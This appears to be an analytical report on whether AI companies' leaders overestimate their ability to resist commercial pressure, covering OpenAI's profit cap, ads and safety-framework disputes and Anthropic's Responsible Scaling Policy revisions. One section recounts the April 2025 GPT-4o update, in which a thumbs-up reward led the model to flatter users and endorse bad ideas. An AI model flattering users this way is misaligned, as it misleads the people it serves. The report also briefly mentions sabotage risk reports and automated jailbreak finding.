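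*Interactions between Medical Residents and Drug Companies* reports a French survey carried out after the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' heart valves. Residents with negative or neutral opinions of the industry had less contact with it than those with favourable opinions. The same difficulty arises here, because the first group may have avoided contact due to their opinions, or contact may have made the second group's opinions more favourable.

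Beliefs may affect exposure less than the theory of restraint bias implies. In *Of principles and pens*, all 13 residents who considered conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them, and all 18 who objected to pens had accepted pens. A person in that position can stop accepting the gift, live with the inconsistency, or decide that the gift was harmless after all, and the last is the easiest.

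Reminding doctors of the sacrifices they made for their training can make them more willing to accept gifts. In 2009 Sah and Loewenstein surveyed 301 residents in paediatrics and family medicine for a randomised experiment, *Because I'm Worth It*. One group answered only questions about whether gifts were acceptable. A second group first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made for their training, and a third also considered whether such sacrifices might justify accepting gifts. The share willing to accept gifts was 21.7% in the first group, 47.5% in the second and 60.3% in the third, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Bad Medicine*.

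The residents were randomly assigned their questions, so the reminder must have caused most of the difference. They had made their sacrifices long before the survey, and recalling them did not change how a gift would affect a prescription. The result supports the idea that people find reasons to accept what they want, but not restraint bias in particular, because the residents in the second and third groups may have felt more deserving without feeling any better able to resist influence. The experiment also recorded only what the residents said they would accept.

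To tell whether the belief or the gifts came first, researchers would have to ask doctors how susceptible they are before the first gift arrives and then count the gifts. Mooney and colleagues came close to this design. Of the respondents who reported no gifts in 2011, 63 reported gifts in 2024 and 98 still did not. If the 63 had been more dismissive of bias in 2011 than the 98, that would be evidence that the belief came first. The published report does not include this comparison, and the survey questions were about doctors in general, not the respondent's own susceptibility.

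### Executives who already have a stake

An AI executive who owns shares in her company, or has already taken investors' money, is in the position of the trainee after the lunches. If she says the money will not affect safety decisions, she may have believed this beforehand and accepted the money because of it, as the restraint-bias hypothesis requires. Or she may have come to believe it because she had accepted the money. She would say the same thing in either case, so her statement alone is poor evidence that confidence led to the deal.

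This is a further reason to prefer early statements, such as Greg Brockman's notes from 2017, although the prospect of a stake can also bias a person. But companies raise money repeatedly, so a statement made after one round still comes before the next and can be used to test whether confident leaders go on to accept harder terms than doubtful ones. Each deal may make leaders more confident, and that confidence may then make the next deal easier to accept. The studies of doctors are consistent with this loop but do not demonstrate it.

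Executives' sincerity is little evidence that they are unbiased, because people with a self-serving bias sincerely believe their own conclusions. For example, a company might promise to hold back any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, then get ambiguous test results when a delay would lose it a large contract. Its executives conclude that the test was too strict. They may be right, and they will feel that they are learning from evidence, which is one of the rival explanations for changes to safety frameworks. One check is whether they look as hard for flaws in tests that clear a model for release. If they question only the inconvenient results, bias is the more likely explanation.

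Comparing what executives say about themselves with what they say about rivals also helps. A leader who expects investors to corrupt other companies but not her own resembles the residents who thought only their colleagues were susceptible. She could still be right if her company has precautions that the others lack.

The size of the effect on doctors does not carry over to AI developers. A founder's shares can be worth many millions of times more than a $35 meal, and nobody knows whether the bias grows with the stake. A large stake is also harder to overlook and may attract scrutiny that a lunch does not. The advertising experiment suggests that admitting that commercial pressure affects everyone will do little to protect a company. Its leaders would probably learn more by revisiting a specific decision they made and working out whether they would have made it without the money.

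## OpenAI: outside capital under a profit cap, and advertising under a promise of independence

OpenAI has twice taken on commercial pressure along with a stated safeguard against it. In 2019 it began taking investors' money under a cap on their profits, and in 2026 it put advertisements into its chatbot, ChatGPT, under a promise that they would not affect the answers. Both times, before most of the money arrived, its leaders said publicly what they expected to withstand the pressure, so their expectations can be compared with what followed.

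### A promise to step aside and a cap on profits

OpenAI published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit funded by donations. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's leaders expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among staff and backers. They also worried about a race that left no time for safety, so they wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

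Few companies have promised to give up so much. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI, and it was unlikely to have to act on the promise while AGI seemed far away. OpenAI never announced that a rival had met the condition, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company's new principles of April 2026 leave the promise out. By then the heads of several AI companies were predicting AGI within a few years, so OpenAI dropped the promise around the time that keeping it might have become expensive. Its leaders may also have stopped believing in the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that month that AGI "makes people do crazy things" and that the remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody controls it. On that view, helping a front-runner finish first would be a mistake.

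In March 2019, a year after publishing its Charter, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure let it raise such sums while serving its mission. It therefore set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the non-profit's board, and capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected lower caps for later investors.

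Other rules protected the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

All this looks like self-binding, and it made OpenAI less attractive to investors. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), the company explained that without a cap it might try to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The company had thought about commercial pressure and described it fairly.

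Below the cap, an investor gains from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder does. Investors capped at 100 times their investment would therefore push for growth like any others until the company had succeeded on an enormous scale. Lower caps take effect sooner, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in just under four years.

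In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI's leaders also said they believed they could create the most value "by focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that they hoped to work out how to earn a return only after they had built safe AGI. Fifteen months later, the company began selling access to its GPT-3 language model.

### Microsoft's money and the board's power

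Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, the co-founder whose private notes from 2017 were full of doubt, saw no contradiction between the deal and OpenAI's founding ideals. He told Fortune (2019) that the company could license its technology but was not obliged to, and that if a licence was "contrary to the mission, we won't do it".

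This is close to a pure statement of confidence in one's own restraint, made early and in public. It is also nearly impossible to test, because Brockman named no condition that could settle a dispute about it. In September 2020, for example, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. A critic might say that handing a powerful model to one corporation was contrary to the mission, and OpenAI might say that the money paid for the mission. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and committed a further $10 billion in 2023, by which time OpenAI depended on it for computing power as well as cash.

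In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, which would try within four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later, and the company's total roughly tripled each year from 2023, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 supply would have been about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

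Even so, the team seems not to have received the promised computing power. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never came near the 20%. OpenAI appears never to have published how much it supplied.

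The need for capital does not explain this lapse well, since nobody forced OpenAI to promise so large a share of its computing. Its leaders may have overestimated how much they would give up once products needed it too. They may also have chosen a striking figure to attract researchers, since the announcement was also a recruitment notice.

The non-profit board could enforce these promises by dismissing the chief executive. Altman said in June 2023 that this power was important. On 17 November the board used it, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many of them stood to gain from a pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed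 him were leaving the board.

The episode revealed a weakness in the safeguard. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but could not use it effectively once the staff and the main supplier of money and computing opposed them. OpenAI had gained that supplier's backing, and much of the value of its employees' shares, by taking outside capital. The episode does not show investors overruling a safety decision, however. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, or angry at a board that barely explained itself, as well as worried about their shares.

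### The cap comes off

In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional shares. According to press reports, the investors who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 had already secured the right to ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which would shrink if OpenAI did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year.

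The link from exposure to lapse is unusually direct here, because OpenAI accepted money on terms that made its profit cap expensive to keep and then removed the cap. But its leaders knew the terms when they signed, so they can hardly have been relying on willpower to preserve the cap. By then they wanted it gone. Altman said in May 2025 that a cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

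Under the first plan, the non-profit would also have given up control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It completed the conversion on 28 October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, a debt-like commitment that adds to the commercial pressure on it.

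A rough calculation made for this report shows what the non-profit gave up. Suppose the company is worth V and its investors and employees can claim at most C in total under their caps. The non-profit would have received V − C under the old structure and receives 0.26V under the new one, so the old structure gives it more whenever V is more than about 1.35 times C. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. If V were 100 times C, the non-profit's share under the old structure would have been 99%. The calculation leaves out the non-profit's right to receive additional shares later, and it assumes that OpenAI could have reached the same value with the cap in place, which the company denies.

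The two attorneys general allowed the conversion on conditions, some of which are stronger than what they replaced. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. It made these commitments to officials who can take it to court, whereas it made the Charter's promises to the world in general. However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the committee's power has not been publicly tested on a release worth a great deal of money.

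*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company removed "safely" from its mission when it restructured. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traced the wording through the non-profit's annual filings and found that the 2024 version keeps only the aim that AGI should benefit "all of humanity". But that wording is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also lacked "safely". The change to the filings is therefore weak evidence of a lapse. The removal of the profit cap is much better evidence, because the cap affected what people were paid.

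### What the founders expected in private

The lawsuit that revealed Brockman's notes also made public many private messages among the founders, including Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI steeply discounted computing power if it would promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Altman then negotiated a new offer that did not require OpenAI to promote anything and let either side end the deal at any time. The founders were wary of conditions on outside support and willing to negotiate to remove them. Those negotiations can be compared with the conditions of 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI needed a thousand times as much money.

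A year later, their main fear was that one person would gain control. During the quarrel over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his proposed structure could leave him with absolute control over AGI. In the same message, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive. They appear to have worried less about the slower effect of having thousands of shareholders, including their own employees, who would all gain from growth. Sutskever's unease about an ordinary corporation, recorded in the notes of their 2017 call, is the closest they came to that concern.

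The messages also support the explanation that OpenAI simply needed the money. In December 2018, Musk, who had left the board and had no reason to flatter the company's plans, told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

The verdict does not settle whether the founders betrayed a promise. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so they never reached the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their role was advisory (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding the same day. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued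 that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*).

### From last resort to a billion dollars a year

At Harvard in May 2024, Altman called advertising "a last resort" as a business model and said combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling". He said he would still accept ads if they were the only way to give everyone access to good services. A year later he was more relaxed about ads in general, but said that changing an answer because someone had paid for it would destroy users' trust.

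OpenAI postponed advertising again on 2 December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. So the company could hold back a source of revenue for about six weeks, at least when a better product seemed more urgent.

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced ads for US users of its free service and of Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The company's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads will not influence answers or appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", and that advertisers will not see conversations. It also states that OpenAI will not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and will put users' trust ahead of revenue. The company expected to refine how ads appeared, but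 wrote that its commitment to users "won't change".

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at the company, resigned that day and explained why in the New York Times. She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they believed it had nothing to sell them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. But she argued that later ones might not, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules.

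Hitzig's argument is nearly the same as the restraint-bias hypothesis, though she doesn't use that name, and she made it before the results were known. OpenAI and Hitzig, one of its own researchers, had made opposite forecasts about the same rules.

The advertising business grew quickly. By the end of August its revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83 and says there were 20,000 advertisers in late August. But in April OpenAI had forecast $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*, and by August it was under pressure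 to justify its valuation before a stock-market listing that it has since postponed.

### What happened to the rules

| Promise or plan in early 2026 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ads never influence answers | Still promised; outsiders cannot check |
| Advertisers do not see conversations | Still promised |
| No ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health | Many health, finance and legal topics open; personal illness and hardship still closed |
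| Guardrails against narrow targeting | Advertisers can use custom audiences |
| Ads at the bottom of answers, to start with | Visual ads also appear while ChatGPT generates an image |
| A way to use ChatGPT without ads | Still promised |

The rule on sensitive topics changed first. In April, about two months after the test began, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, according to the company's change log, cited in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI called this a "more precise approach". It revised its rules on who could advertise, and where, four times between March and August, but in August it still barred ads for legal advice. The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allows licensed US lawyers to advertise, including for personal injury and immigration cases, and allows approved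 US advertisers to sell personal loans, health insurance and medical tests.

OpenAI kept part of the rule. It still excludes ads from conversations in which someone discloses a sensitive health condition, grief, serious financial hardship or urgent legal trouble, and it bans political advertising. But the people most likely to want a personal injury lawyer or a loan are often those in trouble. OpenAI now has to distinguish someone with a general question about debt from someone desperate about it, mostly by automated means. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

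SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking tools, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July. Ads appeared on 28.69% of the prompts it classed as healthcare, compared with 25.94% of all prompts. Search Engine Journal points out that these were shopping-type queries, not personal conversations about illness, so the results do not show that OpenAI broke its placement rules.

The change can be read as a lapse, because OpenAI weakened a stated limit within months and opened some lucrative categories of advertising. But OpenAI had described the exclusion as applying during the test, and it said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), its announcement of 9 February, that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so the limit allowed for later change. OpenAI's failure to correct the announcement is harder to defend. It updated the text three times, most recently in August, but left in the sentence about keeping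 ads away from sensitive or regulated topics, which would have misinformed a user who relied on it.

The format of the ads is also becoming more like that of the answers. OpenAI introduced the visual ads in October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). In August it had said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported on work towards ads that hold a conversation, and warned that they could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content. None of this breaks the promise that ads do not affect answers. But if an ad talks like ChatGPT, users may find it hard to tell the ad from an answer, and the promise will protect them less.

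### How a model can learn to please without anyone asking

There is no public evidence that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers. An earlier episode suggests how commercial incentives could influence the answers without anyone at the company deciding to break the promise. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

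In early May, OpenAI published its own account of the cause. During training, a model receives rewards for answers that score well and learns to give more like them. The update added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the one that had limited flattery. The model then did well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

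OpenAI unintentionally built a model that flattered users. The company followed a measure of user satisfaction that sounded harmless, and when testers were uneasy despite favourable numbers, it trusted the numbers. This resembles the doctors' self-serving bias more than a smoker's craving.

Advertising revenue could work in a similar way. Suppose OpenAI compares two versions of a model, and users of one click on more ads because its answers say a little more about things to buy. If revenue counts at all in the choice, the company may pick that version, even though no advertiser has altered an answer. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, and its promise not to optimise for time spent shows that it has considered a related danger. But most campaigns are now billed by the click or aimed at an outcome such as a sale, so the company earns more when users act on what they see. Users noticed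 the flattery within days because it was absurd, but they would probably miss a slight tilt towards shopping. The NYU centre notes that they have no access to the training data or methods that would let them check.

### Who decides what an ambiguous rule means

In February 2026, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had followed its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

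OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company also said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal experts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the framework and concluded it was not ambiguous.

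The company deserves some credit for the rating, which it described as a precaution because it lacked firm evidence that the model had reached the threshold. A developer determined to avoid its own rules could have chosen the lower rating. But the company then settled a doubtful point of interpretation in its own favour, when it had a product ready to ship and there was no independent body to appeal to. Its executives may well have believed that their interpretation was correct.

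A lapse of this kind also costs a company little. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly a millionth of OpenAI's value. A company could foresee such a lapse and still risk it.

### Overconfidence or need

OpenAI turned to outside capital mostly because it needed the money. Its founders thought in 2017 that they would have to raise $10 billion. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion in a single round, most of it from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. No donor was going to supply that much. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 argument that those who pay for training runs costing billions will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. If they are right, a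 company that wants to stay at the frontier will face this pressure even if its leaders doubt they can resist it.

The authorship of the 2019 announcement supports the same conclusion. Brockman and Sutskever signed it, and both had privately expressed doubts less than two years before. They took the money anyway, with a safeguard that reflected those doubts. Their clearest mistake was underestimating how much the company would need to spend. That doesn't show that they overestimated their restraint, but it made any such overestimate more likely to matter, because a structure designed to raise billions had to hold up when the company needed more than a hundred billion.

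Some of the record fits overconfidence better. OpenAI's leaders expected to stay away from commercial products, but fifteen months later they were selling one. They promised a fifth of their computing power to safety research and apparently did not deliver it. If they meant what they wrote, in both cases they misjudged their own future conduct before the pressure came. The hypothesis also requires that such misjudgments led them to take on more pressure, but no public document shows that OpenAI would have raised less money, or refused Microsoft's terms, if its leaders had trusted themselves less.

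Advertising is a better candidate for restraint bias because OpenAI needed the money less. It had $20 billion in revenue in 2025 and closed its $122 billion round within two months of showing the first ad. Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year would add only 5% to its 2025 revenue. OpenAI did have reasons to want more, since it projected $115 billion in capital spending by 2029, had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, and could reasonably expect advertising to grow. Still, it was freer to refuse advertising than it had been to refuse outside capital in 2019, and it gave unusually firm assurances that its rules would hold.

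But Altman's change of mind doesn't fit the theory well. In 2024, when OpenAI had no advertisers, the empathy gap should have made advertising look harmless to him, but he found it unsettling. He grew more comfortable with it as costs rose and the revenue got closer, which looks more like self-serving bias. Internal estimates from late 2025 of how much pressure advertising would put on the rules could show whether executives expected the pressure and accepted it, or didn't foresee it. Hitzig's forecast has so far been more accurate than the company's on sensitive topics, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which is more accurate on the independence of the answers.

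## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a promise to pause and its removal

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 the company published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long account of how the promise had affected people inside the company, including those who had to judge whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger it.

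### If-then commitments and an escape clause

Anthropic (2026), announcing the rewrite, described the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

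*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company hoped this would make its teams treat safeguards as a condition of launching anything. A version 2 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left some room for delay. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were available, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

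A footnote in the 2023 version also said that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, of October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

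The first clause covered something like a war. The second covered ordinary competition with a less careful rival, which was the situation Anthropic was most likely to face. It therefore released Anthropic from its promise to pause under the kind of pressure the promise was meant to resist.

### What people understood the policy to promise

Few people outside the company seem to have paid much attention to the footnote. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In its report on the removal of the pledge, Time magazine wrote that Anthropic's leaders had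 for years cited it as evidence that the company would "withstand market incentives" to rush.

One critic who commented on Karnofsky's account said that staff went further in private, and recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to get this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that", though he could not remember hearing such assurances himself.

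The critic had raised the matter with employees because of an older dispute over whether Anthropic had once promised not to advance the frontier of AI at all. Some people who dealt with the company in its early years, reportedly including investors, understood that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made that promise. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document that was hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version outperformed its rivals on most common tests.

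Many employees denied that the company had ever made the promise. The evidence for it is mostly people's memories of private conversations, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic broke its word or its listeners heard what they hoped to hear. But the critic reports that employees said the RSP, unlike any vague statements about the frontier, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

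Amodei (2026) has since explained, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic hoped to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He acknowledges that this works better if Anthropic leads the field, but that leading also speeds the field up. He believes that the company's record vindicates the strategy on the whole, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. On his account, Anthropic deliberately accepted competitive pressure because it would otherwise have had less influence over its rivals.

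### The first threshold

Anthropic had some small lapses in its first year under the policy, which it disclosed itself. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to give the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

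The first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would be of little help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. It had no proof that the model was dangerous, but it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic later reported that it had put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

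Karnofsky regards the classifiers as the policy's best result. To make them work, Anthropic had to build them into its products, keep them cheap and fast, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and agree on exemptions. Many busy teams had to cooperate, and Karnofsky thinks they would not have done so without a public goal that the leadership supported. He is less sure that protection against this one kind of misuse deserved so much of the company's attention.

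Anthropic narrowed the security half of ASL-3 on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the safeguards. The standard required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft, but already excluded theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees under the influence of a foreign government. An amended footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor.

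According to Karnofsky, some people at the company thought ASL-3 required it to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard did not cover theft by such employees. He believes the company probably met this weaker requirement without its most demanding new measure, a limit on how fast data could leave its network.

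Anthropic's requirement could be read in an easier or a harder way, and shortly before it took effect, the company wrote the easier reading into the policy. This was a lapse, but a fairly mild one, because Anthropic published the change and the harder standard might have delayed the model for a long time to stop a handful of its own staff. Still, the episode shows how the company responded when a requirement exceeded what it could do on time, while its pledge to pause was still in force.

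### Version 3.0

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, AI R&D-4, which the company defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the existing policy required Anthropic to publish a detailed case that it had the risks of misalignment under control. On 10 February the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. It had therefore written a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. On 24 February it published version 3.0 of the policy, which had neither that threshold nor the promise to pause.

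Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would respond to rising capabilities with stronger regulation, but they had not. And a company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels on its own. The think tank RAND, for example, has judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

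| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Promised, with an escape clause | Removed |
| Security against theft by state-level hackers | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Written safety case once AI can do entry-level research | Required | Removed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | A risk category | Removed |
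| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept |
| Compliance officer and anonymous reporting channel | Required | Kept |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | No separate category | A new risk category |
| Risk Reports covering public and some internal models | None | Added, every three to six months |
| Roadmap of safety goals | None | Added, as public goals, not hard commitments |
| Matching a rival's more effective safeguards | None | Added, if the cost is comparable |

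Anthropic kept every safeguard it was already using but gave up promises about the future, which had not yet required much sacrifice. Williams and Freund also point out that it reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so too, or if it has a clear lead. In theory both policies could lead to the same result, since both depend on what others do. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to announce publicly that it was lowering its standards, whereas under the new one it can simply continue with the weaker safeguards.

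Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened outside control by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and requiring it to approve the reviewers. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and is still the latest version listed on the company's policy page, which was updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

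Anthropic has also met at least one of its new goals early. In February it planned to develop, by January 2027, an automated way of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It stated that it had "moderate confidence" of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and a goal of this kind does not require it to give up revenue.

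In late November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by six weeks, Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company can slow down without having promised to, but the training delay is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought the old commitments might have required.

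### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes significant responsibility for the change. Before joining Anthropic, he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He writes that the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, but never to bring about a long voluntary pause. He thought it just possible that a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat because of their policies, but he did not count on it. METR's first proposal already included an escape clause that let a company carry on because of reckless rivals, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe.

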